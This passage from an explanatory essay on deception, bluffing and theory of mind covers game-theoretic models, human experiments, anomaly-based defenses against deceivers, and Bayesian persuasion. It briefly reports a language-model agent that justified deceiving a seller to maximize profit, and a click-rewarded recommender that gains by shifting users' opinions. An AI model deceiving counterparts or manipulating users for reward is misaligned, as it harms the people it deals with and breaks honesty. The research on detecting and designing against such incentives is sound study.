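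Learners can also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 preschoolers a toy that could squeak, light up, play music and show a reversed reflection. The experimenter told one group she would show them how the toy worked, made it squeak twice, and left them to play. These children discovered an average of 0.72 functions out of the other three. Children who saw no demonstration discovered 1.15, and those who saw the experimenter make it squeak, apparently by accident, discovered 1.2.

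If a teacher knows everything a toy can do and shows one function, a child can reasonably infer that there are no others. That inference should disappear if the teacher has no chance to finish, and it did when the experimenter gave the same lesson but broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. These children discovered an average of 1.3 of the other functions, which makes it unlikely that the first group was simply copying the adult.

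In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing the lesson given to another child, but not after overhearing it given to an adult. Bonawitz and colleagues had predicted this difference because teachers fit a lesson to what the listener already knows. A child can assume that another child knows about as much as she does, but an adult might need to see only part of what the toy can do.

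## A buyer who misleads a price-setting seller

A house buyer who hides his enthusiasm does so to get a lower price. Alon and colleagues built a small game around such a buyer in their study of revealed and unrevealed preferences. His reward is the value of what he consumes, minus the price and a penalty for walking, with no term for anyone's beliefs. The seller's reward is the price. In simulations, the buyer still misleads the seller once he can predict how she will interpret his choices, and a seller who can predict this deception stops trusting his choices.

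### An apple first, for a cheaper orange

The buyer and seller play the game only once, in three stages. First, the buyer stands between an apple and an orange at opposite ends of a corridor, walks to one and eats it. The seller knows both distances and sees which fruit he takes, but she doesn't know his tastes. Next, she sets a price for each fruit. Finally, he has to buy one of them. The two distances add up to 10, the two prices add up to 10, and so do the values he places on the two fruits. At the start, the seller thinks he is equally likely to value the orange at any number from 0 to 10.

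Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9 steps away, the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5, and nobody makes random errors. A buyer who doesn't think about the seller takes the orange first if he values it at more than its distance. A seller who assumes he is that kind of buyer concludes that he values oranges at 9 or more if he takes the orange first, and at 9 or less if he takes the apple first.

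For each fruit, she looks for the price m that maximizes

m · P(he buys it at price m | his first choice)

If the buyer took the orange, he will certainly pay 9 for another. Above 9, the chance of a sale falls faster than the price rises, so the seller asks 9. If he took the apple, he could value apples at anything from 1 to 10. The chance that he will pay m for one is (10 − m)/9, so her expected revenue is m(10 − m)/9. This is highest when m is 5, so she asks 5 for each fruit.

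| First choice | Payoff from the first fruit | Price of the orange afterwards | Payoff from buying the orange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Apple | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

By taking the apple, the buyer gives up 1 in the first stage and saves 4 in the last. His net gain is 3, less than the seller's loss of 4, because he has eaten a fruit he hardly likes. The pricing rule is a little rough because the seller considers only one fruit at a time. If she counted her revenue from both, she would ask 4.75 for the orange after he took the apple, and his total would be 4.25.

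The seller is now falsely certain that he values oranges at no more than 9. But most of his gain comes from concealing how much he values them. She expected 90% of buyers to take the apple, so she learns little from his choice, and she would have asked 5 even if she had seen nothing. The bluff misleads her more when the distances are less extreme. If the orange is 7 steps away and he values it at 7.5, taking the apple leads her to think that he values oranges at 3.5 on average, and his total is 2 instead of 1.

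### Trust, bluffing and skepticism

A level −1 buyer does not think about the seller, and a level 0 seller trusts his choices. A level 1 buyer bluffs, a level 2 seller expects the bluff, and a level 3 buyer expects her to expect it. The table shows outcomes without random errors when the orange is 7 steps away. The seller's revenue is averaged over all the tastes a buyer might have. If the buyer takes the apple first, every seller in the table asks 5 for each fruit.

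| Buyer | Seller | He takes the orange first if he values it at | Her price for the orange if he does | Her average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level −1 | Level 0 | 7 or more | 7 | 5.60 |
| Level 1 | Level 0 | 8 or more | 7 | 5.40 |
| Level 1 | Level 2 | 8 or more | 8 | 5.60 |
| Level 3 | Level 2 | 8.5 or more | 8 | 5.45 |
| Level −1 | Level 2 | 7 or more | 8 | 5.30 |

A level 1 buyer who prefers oranges gets a total of 2 from bluffing, however much he likes them. Honesty gives him twice the difference between his value for the orange and 7, so he is honest only if he values it at 8 or more. A level 2 seller works this out and asks 8 from anyone who takes the orange. A level 3 buyer expects that price and is honest only if he values the orange at 8.5 or more. Further levels would move his threshold to 8.75 and then 8.875, approaching 9.

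The skeptical seller recovers her revenue without identifying the bluffers. She charges more to the buyers who walk the 7 steps, so honest enthusiasts make up the money she loses to bluffers. When the orange is 9 steps away, she can't recover anything, because every level 1 buyer takes the apple first, whatever his tastes, and she charges all of them 5.

Alon and colleagues simulate buyers who choose by softmax with β = 0.5, which makes these thresholds gradual but preserves the pattern. When one fruit is within about 2 steps, the level 1 buyer takes it regardless of his preference. When his favorite is 7 steps away, he is more likely than not to take it only if he values it at about 7.5 or more. Even when the fruits are equally far away, he takes one he values at 6 only about half the time.

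The level 2 seller responds by ignoring the choice of a very close fruit and asking the same price for both. As the nearer fruit gets further away, she raises its price after the buyer takes it, but by less than the extra distance. She treats the choice of the more distant fruit as strong evidence of his preference, because a buyer with only a mild preference would have bluffed. The level 3 buyer therefore mostly has to behave like a level 1 buyer, since an honest choice would bring him a very high price. He can add only small ruses, and only when the fruits are about equally far away. Alon and colleagues see this as a hint that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off, at least in games like this one.

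### What the choice reveals and what the seller learns

A level −1 buyer's first choice has the most mutual information with his tastes when the fruits are about equally far away. Without random errors, his choice reveals one bit at equal distances and 0.47 bits when the orange is 9 steps away. The level 1 buyer's choice reveals much less when one fruit is close, and in the error-free example it reveals nothing, because every level 1 buyer takes the apple.

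The level 3 buyer can't reduce the mutual information much further. In the simulations, he reveals slightly less than the level 1 buyer at some distances. When the apple is between 3 and 7 steps away, his curve tends to fall where the level 1 buyer's rises and rise where it falls. Alon and colleagues interpret this to mean that he hides more where the level 2 seller has most reason to trust what she sees.

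The level 0 seller's beliefs, as measured by KL divergence, change after every choice, whatever the distances. The level 2 seller's beliefs change less, and not at all when the buyer takes a fruit that is very close. The buyer's actual behavior diverges greatly from what the seller assumes when a level 1 buyer meets a level 0 seller, and much less when a level 3 buyer meets a level 2 seller. The skeptical seller therefore has a more accurate model of the buyer but learns less about his tastes.

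### Three links between an action and a payoff

The buyer's reason for bluffing has a general form, which Alon and colleagues derive in *ℵ-IPOMDP*. An agent's value is its payoff now plus its discounted payoff later. If it changes its policy π, the payoff now changes directly. The later payoff V′ also changes if the other agent responds. Her next policy σ′ depends on her next belief b′, and that belief depends on what the first agent did, so the chain rule of calculus gives

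∂V′/∂π = ∂V′/∂σ′ · ∂σ′/∂b′ · ∂b′/∂π

From right to left, the buyer's action changes the seller's belief, her belief changes the price she sets, and that price changes his payoff. In the first example, choosing the apple changes his payoff by −1 directly and by +4 through her belief.

If any of the three factors is zero, the buyer gains nothing by shaping the seller's belief. The first is zero if she can't see which fruit he takes, the second is zero if she posted her prices before he arrived, and the third is zero if his employer pays for his shopping. In each case, the buyer who values the orange at 9.5 goes back to eating it first.

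Derivatives describe small changes, but the buyer chooses between an apple and an orange. A factor can also be zero for a small change but nonzero for a large one, as with the observer who closes a different street only once her belief drops far enough. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a version that works for such choices. They draw a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if its decision could change its expected payoff through its effect on that variable alone. They prove that a diagram allows this incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the payoff.

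A path in the diagram means that the buyer may have an incentive to shape the seller's belief, but doesn't guarantee it. The seller's belief lies on such a path whatever the distances are, yet a buyer who values the orange at 9 when it is 7 steps away does best by being honest with a level 0 seller. The diagram also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, so a designer can use it to rule out an incentive to shape beliefs but not to predict how often an agent will shape them.

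Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, and her opinions affect what she clicks, so the system can gain by changing them. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from her original opinions. The system may still change her opinions by accident, but it no longer gains from doing so.

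### When the truth pays

The three links determine whether a belief is worth shaping, but not whether a true or a false belief pays more. Suppose the seller is a friend who, instead of setting prices, will give the buyer whichever fruit she thinks he prefers. The orange is again 9 steps away, and he values it at 8.5. If he gives no thought to her, he takes the apple, for a payoff of 0.5. She then gives him another apple, and his total is 2. If he walks to the orange, he loses 0.5 on the trip but receives an orange worth 8.5 to him, so his total is 8. He now goes out of his way to reveal his preference, as the legible robot arm did. (She will think he values oranges at 9 or more, which is slightly too high but does no harm.)

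When two agents receive the same payoff, one can't gain by misleading the other if the other chooses well, because an agent who knows the truth already takes the action that is best for both. A false belief can help only if it compensates for a flaw in how the agent learns or decides, as with the false example that taught a program the right slope. If their payoffs conflict, the action one agent would take if she knew the truth may be bad for the other, who then has a reason to mislead her.

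Alon and colleagues therefore conclude that theory of mind, the ability to model what others believe and want, produces deception or skepticism in combination with conflicting payoffs, not by itself. A language-model agent in *Evolving Deception* (2026) similarly justified deceiving a seller as necessary to maximize the profit margin in its utility function.

However, conflicting interests don't always favor falsehood. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) models a seller who makes the same buyer an offer in each of two periods. With the model's values scaled up, the good is worth either 10 or 5 to the buyer in each period. Only the buyer knows how likely the higher value is, and the seller at first thinks every probability equally likely.

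Suppose the buyer values the good at 10 today and the seller asks 6. If he accepts, he gains 4, but she will ask 10 next time, leaving him no gain. If he refuses, she will ask 5 next time, and he will gain 5 if he values the good at 10 again. He therefore refuses if he thinks there is more than an 80% chance that he will value it at 10 again, so buyers with the strongest long-run demand turn down a good offer.

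At low prices, the same conflict can make a buyer reveal something true. In one equilibrium, some buyers who value the good at 5 today refuse even a price below 5 to prove that they don't value it at 10. They benefit because this lowers the seller's estimate of future demand. In the equilibrium that is best for the seller, she never posts a first price from which she would learn anything. She would do better if she could promise in advance to ignore whatever she learned, because her beliefs would then no longer affect her price. Economists call this problem the ratchet effect.

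Loginova and Taylor look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which the seller knows the buyer's strategy and allows for it. Unlike the level 0 seller, she isn't systematically fooled, but she learns little, and some sales that would benefit both sides don't happen. Their result suggests that concealment can persist even when neither player reasons more deeply than the other.

### Getting the other player wrong

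In the fruit game, the buyer knows the seller's initial beliefs and her pricing rule, so he can predict her price after either choice. Each player also assumes that the other is exactly one level below. The last row of the earlier table shows what happens when this assumption is wrong. A level 2 seller meets a level −1 buyer who values the orange at 7.5 and openly takes it. She overestimates how much he wants the orange, so she asks 8 for it and therefore only 2 for the apple. He buys the apple, and she earns 2 instead of the 7 she would have earned by trusting him. Averaged over all tastes, she earns less when she distrusts an honest buyer than when she trusts one who bluffs.

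In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), Alon names two open problems: having the right model of the other player, and matching the depth of one's reasoning to the opponent and the situation.

The rules of the game also exaggerate the conflict. Because the prices add up to 10 and the buyer must buy something, an overpriced orange means an underpriced apple. His payoff in the last stage is the distance between the orange's price and his value for it, so he gains whether the seller prices it too high or too low. In an ordinary shop, he would gain only if she underestimated what he would pay. The simulations therefore show that reward maximization can produce deception, but not how much deception to expect in real markets.

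Learning agents can estimate the links instead of knowing them. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) train agents in games with hidden roles. An agent predicts how its next few actions will change what each observer believes about its role, and a learned value function estimates how much reward those beliefs will bring. The agent then adjusts its policy to move observers towards the beliefs with the highest estimated value. Nothing in the reward favors hiding or revealing the role.

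One of the games was Avalon, in which two secret spies try to sabotage the missions of three other players. An ordinary learner won 34% of the time. A learner with an added reward for hiding its role at every step won 24%, and one that used the new method to look three steps ahead won 42%, but these differences are within the margin of error. The clear improvement, to 56%, came when the agent looked one step ahead but modeled each observer's view separately. That fits Avalon, where a player needs to inform allies and mislead opponents, although win rates alone don't show which beliefs the agent created.

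Sane and colleagues also prove a limit on the error in the agent's prediction of an observer's belief, which grows in proportion to the number of steps predicted. In a more complex game, an ordinary learner won 10% of the time. An agent that looked three steps ahead won 20% of the time, with a wide margin of error, and one that looked five steps ahead won 7%. The opponents had trained alongside the agent, so it may do less well against opponents it hasn't trained with.

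People also change their behavior to get a lower price. Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, offered people in the United States a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning £5. Before seeing the price, participants answered a survey and learned that a statistical model would use their answers to set it. The researchers had trained the model on answers from people who received a fixed payment and had no reason to misreport, so, like the level 0 seller, it made no allowance for misreporting.

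Some participants answered survey questions about their attitudes to financial risk, which are obviously relevant to a lottery. Their answers differed significantly from those of the first group on seven of the ten questions, and they got lower prices. Others rated film genres, which can also predict how much someone will pay for a lottery ticket, though less obviously. Their answers differed on only two of the ten questions, and the model's estimates of what they would pay did not fall significantly. To bluff successfully, people have to understand how the observer draws conclusions from what they do.

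Bó and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hillenbrand and Hippel that is closer to the fruit game. Shoppers who knew that their searches could raise the price sometimes chose a product that suited them less for a possible discount. A buyer can go further and imitate someone with different tastes in every choice. *The Limits of Optimal Pricing in the Dark* (2021) analyzes this strategy for sellers who initially know nothing about the buyer.

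Participants in the lottery experiment could also pay to hide their answers and get a standard price, which removes the first link. They bought this option more often when the survey was about risk than when it was about films. Participants who took the film survey were more likely not to buy it when it would have saved them money, apparently because they didn't realize that their taste in films could affect the price of a lottery ticket.

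## A bargainer who suspects deception

The skeptical seller protected herself by reasoning one level deeper than the buyer. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon and colleagues build a defense for agents that can't reason that deeply but can notice behavior that fits none of their hypotheses. They test it in the iterated ultimatum game.

The game has 12 rounds. In each round, the sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. If there were only one round, a receiver who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. Over 12 rounds, she can earn more by refusing if that makes the sender offer more later.

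### A generous first offer

The level 0 receiver considers three types of sender, all at level −1. Two are bargainers, one who wants to keep at least 0.1 of each unit and one who wants at least 0.5. Both open with an offer near zero, raise it if she refuses, and never raise it if she accepts. The third type picks every offer at random and ignores her replies. Her best plan is to refuse a bargainer's offers until they stop rising, but to accept any offer from a random sender.

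A level 1 sender, who is also a bargainer, can predict this plan. He opens with a relatively high offer so that she mistakes him for a random sender, then cuts his offers sharply. She keeps accepting because she thinks refusing would change nothing.

One offer is enough to mislead her. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) simulate the same game with very little random error (β = 100). At that setting, a simple bargainer would open with 0.1 about once in 22,000 games, and a random sender would do so once in 11. An opening offer of 0.1 therefore multiplies the odds that the sender is random rather than either bargainer by about 2,000.

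The later cuts don't reveal that he isn't random, because a random sender is exactly as likely to offer 0.1 in every round as to make any other particular sequence of offers. The repetition therefore doesn't count against the random type when she applies Bayes' rule. In the simulations, she believes throughout the game that he is random. He keeps 40% more than she expects if he wants at least 0.1 of each unit, and 70% more if he wants at least 0.5.

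Alon and colleagues use the game to illustrate four conditions for deception:

- The deceiver expects to gain at least as much from it as from any other policy.
- For some period, the victim thinks a wrong type at least as likely as the deceiver's true type.
- The false belief makes the victim act in a way that is worse for her and better for the deceiver.
- The deceiver reasons more deeply than the victim, so she remains unaware of the deception.

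The third condition compares her reward with what she would have earned if she had seen through him. She can't calculate what she would have earned, so the researchers estimate her loss by subtracting the reward she expected from the one she got.

These conditions are both too broad and too narrow. A tie satisfies the second condition, so keeping a victim undecided can count as deception. The fourth excludes a bluff between two poker players who reason equally deeply, although the researchers cite poker as a standard example. They also call the level 0 receiver's strategic refusals deceptive, even though the simple bargainers she influences have no beliefs about her that could be false.

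### When no known type fits

The level 0 receiver has no hypothesis for a sender who imitates a random one, but she can check whether any type she does know would behave as he has. After each round, the defense takes her through four steps:

1. For each type, she simulates 200 sequences of offers that it might have made so far, given her replies.
2. She compresses the simulated sequences and the real one with gzip, a program that shortens files by exploiting repetition. A type fails if the real sequence shrinks much more or much less than most of its simulated ones.
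3. She compares her total earnings with the totals she would have expected from each type. A type fails if the real total is unusually low or unusually high.
4. She permanently rules out any type that has failed either test. If at least one type is left, she plays as before. If none is left, she refuses every offer for the rest of the game.

Two settings, δ for the offers and ω for the earnings, determine how strict the tests are. Each is the share of simulated results that she treats as too high, and also the share she treats as too low. At 0.1, the middle 80% pass, and at 0.3, the middle 40% do.

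Twelve identical offers are more repetitive than almost any other sequence a random sender could produce, even though every particular sequence may be equally likely. Twelve offers of 0.1 would also give her much too little. If she accepts everything, they total 1.2 units, whereas a random sender gives her 6 on average, and the lowest total that passes at ω = 0.1 is about 4.6.

A level 1 sender who knows about the tests can simulate them along with the rest of her reasoning, so he can predict exactly which offer would trigger the punishment. But to avoid it, he has to vary his offers and let her earn roughly what a random sender would have given her, which removes most of the gain from imitating one. If he ignores the tests, he earns nothing in the remaining rounds. The punishment also hurts her, but he knows she has committed to it, so she doesn't have to build a reputation for carrying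 it out.

The threat of punishment only partly deters deception. In the simulations, the sender who wants at least 0.1 still pretends to be random, with more varied and more generous offers. Once staying within the limits no longer benefits him, he makes an offer that triggers the punishment. The threat also weakens as the game goes on, because he has fewer rounds left to lose.

### Fairer, but sometimes poorer

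Alon and colleagues tested five values of δ and five of ω, with 50 runs for each of the 25 combinations (a caption in the paper gives the number as 20).

| Sender | Receiver's average reward per round without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at low settings, and far less at high ones |
| Deceiver who wants at least 0.1 | 0.1 | About 0.2 at the best settings, and less than 0.05 at the worst |
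| Deceiver who wants at least 0.5 | 0.1 | More than 0.1 only when δ and ω are both 0.1 |

With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. But a more equal outcome isn't always better for the receiver. Against the deceiver who wants at least half, most settings trigger the punishment early, and the gap narrows because both players lose.

The random sender, who isn't deceiving anyone, often gets punished too. His chance of triggering the punishment during the game is below 50% at the lowest settings and close to 100% at the highest. One reason is that the tests run every round and a single failure is permanent. At a setting of 0.1, a test that excludes a tenth of the results at each end will fail a random sender up to a fifth of the time.

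At low settings, the receiver loses about 0.1 per round with a random sender and gains at most about 0.1 with a deceiver. On these figures, the defense is worthwhile only if she meets deceivers at least as often as random senders. No single combination of settings was best against all three kinds of sender.

The tests detect a mismatch, which need not be deception. An unusually generous sender can fail the earnings test, and so can one whose habits she has misjudged. A deceiver who imitates another type closely enough will pass. She also learns nothing from the defense about what he is planning, so she can't work out a better response than a general punishment.

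### Reasoning one level deeper

The alternative is to understand the deception. Alon and colleagues demonstrate this in a second game, in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. One of two payoff tables applies for all 12 rounds. The row player knows which one it is, and the column player has to infer it from his moves, since neither sees any scores until the end. The first table gives the row player these payoffs:

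| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |

The second table swaps the left and middle columns of the first and reverses the signs in the right column. A level −1 row player therefore prefers the top row in the first table and the bottom row in the second. When a level 0 column player sees him choose the top row, she infers that the first table applies and picks the middle column, so neither player wins anything.

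A level 1 row player who has the first table opens with the bottom row. A column player who doesn't expect a trick infers from this that they have the second table. She picks the left-hand column, thinking it is safe, and loses 4 points. He finishes ahead of her by 7 points on average, when the largest possible difference in a round is 8. A level 2 column player expects the trick, so she infers the first table from the same move. She picks the right-hand column and wins 2 points from him whenever he plays the bottom row.

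The level 1 player can't understand her behavior and puts it down to random error. If he has the anomaly test, he can at least recognize that no level 0 player would behave this way. He then switches to the row with the better worst case. This is the top row, which an honest player would have chosen anyway, and both players get nothing. The same defense can therefore protect a deceiver whose intended victim has outwitted him.

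Deeper reasoning also helps in the ultimatum game. In the 2024 simulations, a level 2 receiver knows that a sender who seems random may be a bargainer in disguise, and she bluffs in return. Even if she would be happy with any amount, she refuses low offers to make him think she insists on at least 0.35. The sender who wants to keep at least half then improves his offers. He still has an advantage, since he never has to offer more than 0.4, but it is smaller.

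### How people design and detect lies

People can't reason to unlimited depth either. Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026), in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, review evidence that people make consistent mistakes about what others believe and are generally poor at spotting deception. According to one theory, people assume honesty unless something makes them suspicious, and discover most lies later, from confessions or new evidence. On this account, detecting a lie is more like noticing an anomaly than simulating a liar.

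Many experiments on lying leave out the risk of getting caught, so liars have little reason to think about their audience. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) uses a game that includes this risk. Both players see a box of red and blue marbles. The sender draws ten and reports how many are red, and the receiver accepts or rejects the report without seeing the draw. In one version, if she accepts, the sender scores a point for each marble he reported as red, and she scores a point for each of the rest. If she rejects a lie, she gains 5 points and he loses 5. If she rejects a true report, both score as if she had accepted it, except that she also loses 5 points.

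With these payoffs, the receiver should reject a report of k red marbles only if the probability that it is false is above

5/k

She should therefore reject a claim of ten if she thinks it more than 50% likely to be a lie, and never reject a claim of five or fewer. The sender has to weigh the size of a lie against the risk that she will reject it. If he has drawn four red marbles, claiming eight is worthwhile as long as she would reject that claim less than 31% of the time. If he has drawn seven, the limit is 8%, because he has less to gain from the lie.

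Oey and colleagues had 212 students play 100 rounds, switching roles each round, against a computer that they believed was another person. Senders lied more when the truth was worse for them, as the payoffs imply. Among senders who earned points for red, each additional red marble drawn lowered the odds of a lie by about a quarter. People also adjusted the size of their lies and their judgments about which reports were lies according to the proportion of red marbles in the box.

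That adjustment argues against two simpler explanations. If people lied only a little so they could keep seeing themselves as honest, or if they thought receivers were guessing, the contents of the box wouldn't affect their lies. A second experiment gave stronger evidence. When the receiver's beliefs about the world differed from the sender's, senders fitted their lies to the receiver's beliefs.

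When a liar reasons about a detector who reasons about a liar, the reasoning can cycle without settling. The model that Oey and colleagues use therefore has each player expect a mixture of opponents who reason to different depths, and respond to the average. Unlike the level 2 receiver in the ultimatum game, such a player never becomes certain that the other is exactly one level below.

People seem to find it easier to plan a deception than to reason back from its traces. In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues asked 100 people to draw routes through an apartment for someone fetching a snack from the fridge. They told half of the participants that the person was stealing the snack, would drop crumbs on the way back, and wanted to avoid suspicion. This group's return routes were about two floor tiles longer than the other group's and often wandered around the kitchen, while the two groups'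 routes to the fridge were about equally long. The result fits a model in which a thief minimizes a weighted sum of route length and the chance that a naive detective will accuse him.

Another 100 people saw where the crumbs had fallen and judged which of two residents had taken the snack. Those who knew that the thief had tried to mislead them were about 10 points less certain, on a scale that ran 50 points in each direction. Some added doubt is reasonable, since crumbs reveal less about a thief who chose his route with the crumbs in mind. But a simple rule that used only the distances from each resident to the fridge and to the crumbs predicted the suspicious detectives' answers better than the recursive model did, so the judgments don't show that people reasoned by simulating the thief.

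### What looks suspicious

Observers often have to decide whether to intervene before anyone has done anything wrong. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues showed 30 people videos of robots in a warehouse and a hospital, and of trucks and planes delivering chemicals. Viewers knew that some goals were dangerous and that someone might have tampered with the robots. They could press one button to mark behavior as suspicious, then another to stop it.

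The ambiguous agents made a dangerous goal and a safe one seem about equally likely. The deceptive ones repeatedly broke off their approach to the dangerous goal and headed for an arbitrary place. The loitering ones went straight to the area around the dangerous goal and moved randomly within it.

| Behavior | Marked as suspicious | Steps before that | Distance from the nearest dangerous goal at that point | Actions between "suspicious" and "stop" |
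|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a safe goal | 23% | 13.6 | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| Straight to a dangerous goal | 92% | 16.2 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Ambiguous | 85% | 23.9 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Deceptive | 88% | 30.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Loitering | 87% | 22.3 | 14.6 | 8.2 |

Agents that hid their goal gained time, but most still attracted suspicion. Some of the delay came from deceptive routes being longer, but the deceptive and ambiguous agents also got about three steps closer to a dangerous goal before people reacted. People stayed suspicious of loitering agents the longest before deciding to stop them.

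People also marked almost a quarter of the harmless agents as suspicious and stopped about one in eight. The warning about tampering probably contributed to this, and they made the mistake more often with the chemical deliveries, which were harder to follow. Their suspicion depended on what they had reason to expect as well as on what they saw, as it did for the people who learned to distrust a deceptive robot arm.

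### When deeper reasoning backfires

A bargainer can become too suspicious even if she applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The level 2 receiver in the 2024 simulations assumes her sender is either random or a level 1 deceiver. Because each random-looking offer could be part of a trick, she needs five rounds on average to recognize a random sender, while a level 0 receiver needs two.

She loses more when she meets a simple bargainer. He opens by offering nothing. In her model, no deceiver pretending to be random would do that, so she concludes that he must be random. She then accepts most of what he offers. Since he raises his offers only after a refusal, they stay low, and she never sees the evidence that would correct her. A level 0 receiver would have recognized him at once and refused until he offered as much as 0.5.

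Alon and colleagues propose this as a mechanism behind paranoia, in which people see hostile intentions in innocent behavior. The simulations fit that description only in part. The receiver who is slow to recognize a random sender suspects a trick that isn't there. But the receiver who loses most to a simple bargainer wrongly believes he is random, which makes her passive rather than hostile. The researchers describe experiments that could test whether people with high paranoia reason too deeply about simple partners, but present no human data.

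The level 2 receiver suspects a trick only if she thinks the sender chooses his actions deliberately. When the researchers made all the non-random players much more erratic (β = 1), she mistook a random sender for a level 1 bargainer making unintended errors, so his random behavior didn't make her suspicious.

The anomaly test can also explain unfounded suspicion, without any deep reasoning by the receiver. A level 0 receiver whose tests are too strict will punish a random sender without any idea of what he might be plotting. Adding the test would not solve the level 2 receiver's problem either. A simple bargainer's persistently low offers would eventually fail it, and she would then refuse everything, including the better offers that her refusals led him to make.

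A more direct remedy is to let her consider every level below her own, as the players in the marble game's model do. She could then recognize a simple bargainer as well as a deceiver, but she would have to simulate many more types. Alternatively, she could lower her level once she learns that her partner isn't trying to deceive her.

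## A prosecutor facing a judge who knows the strategy

The seller and the bargainer lost money because they misjudged how the other player chose his actions. An observer who knows the planner's strategy can't make that mistake, but the planner can still influence what she does. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how, using the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who knows his strategy.

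### Sixty convictions from thirty guilty defendants

Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know this. The judge scores 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor scores 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He doesn't know who is guilty, but he chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report the full result.

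The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30 guilty defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that comes out positive for every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones.

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's belief in guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
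| Negative | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 defendants although she knows that only 30 of them are guilty. The prosecutor can't get more convictions, because any more false positives would push her belief in guilt below 50% after a positive result, and she would acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when she is indifferent. If she acquitted instead, the prosecutor could still get almost 60 convictions with slightly fewer false positives.

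The judge gains nothing from the investigation, because she gives the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she acquitted everyone. But she has no false belief, since half of the defendants she considers 50% likely to be guilty are in fact guilty. The prosecutor has seen the same result and shares her belief. He limits what she can learn, which is closer to concealment than to deception.

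### Why the judge is right on average

Let s be a result of the investigation. By Bayes' rule, the judge's belief after seeing it is

P(guilty | s) = P(s | guilty) · P(guilty) / P(s)

To find her average belief, multiply both sides by P(s) and add up over all the results:

Σ P(s) · P(guilty | s) = P(guilty) · Σ P(s | guilty) = P(guilty)

The last step holds because the probabilities of the possible results for a guilty defendant add up to one. The judge's beliefs after the investigation therefore average to her belief before it, whatever the prosecutor chooses. In the example, 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%.

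The same algebra limits how far he can move her from the truth. Among guilty defendants only, her average belief in guilt is

Σ P(s | guilty) · P(guilty | s) = Σ P(s) · P(guilty | s)² / P(guilty) ≥ P(guilty)

The inequality holds because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. So the judge's belief in the truth can't fall on average. For guilty defendants, her average belief in their guilt rises from 30% to 50%, and for innocent ones, her average belief in their innocence rises from 70% to 79%.

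Both results require the judge to know how likely each outcome of the investigation is for guilty and innocent defendants. If she wrongly thinks that the investigation never produces a false positive, she will be certain of guilt after every positive. Her average belief in guilt will then be 60%, and her average belief in the innocence of innocent defendants will fall to 57%.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, by choosing the right investigation, the prosecutor can produce any set of beliefs that averages to the prior.

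### When persuasion pays

Let v(μ) be the prosecutor's expected payoff when the judge's belief in guilt is μ. This payoff is 0 when μ is below 50% and 1 otherwise. An investigation with two possible results can leave the judge with one of two beliefs. If we join the points for those beliefs on a graph of v with a straight line, the line's height at the judge's prior belief is the prosecutor's average payoff.

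The most he can get is the height of the graph's concave envelope at the prior. The concave envelope is the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and never bends upwards, like a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph. In the example, it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as her belief goes from 0% to 50%, then stays flat. At 30%, the envelope is at 0.6 and v is at 0. He gains from persuasion if and only if the envelope is above the graph at the prior. If 70% of defendants were guilty, she would convict them all anyway, so he would gain nothing.

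The test also shows how much the prosecutor should reveal. Suppose the judge sets a sentence between 0 and 1, and he wants it to be long. If the sentence is proportional to her belief, v is a straight line and no investigation changes the average sentence. If the sentence is the square of her belief, v curves upwards and he should reveal everything, which raises the average from 0.09 to 0.30. If it is the square root, v curves the other way and he should reveal nothing, because revealing everything would lower the average from 0.55 to 0.30.

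The strategy works only if the prosecutor cannot fake a result. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is realistic where rules force disclosure, as when the United States Supreme Court requires prosecutors to hand over material evidence that favors the accused, or when researchers must register a drug trial before it starts. They also prove that no other form of communication would give the prosecutor a larger gain. If he could say whatever he liked, he would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore him.

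### Talk that costs nothing

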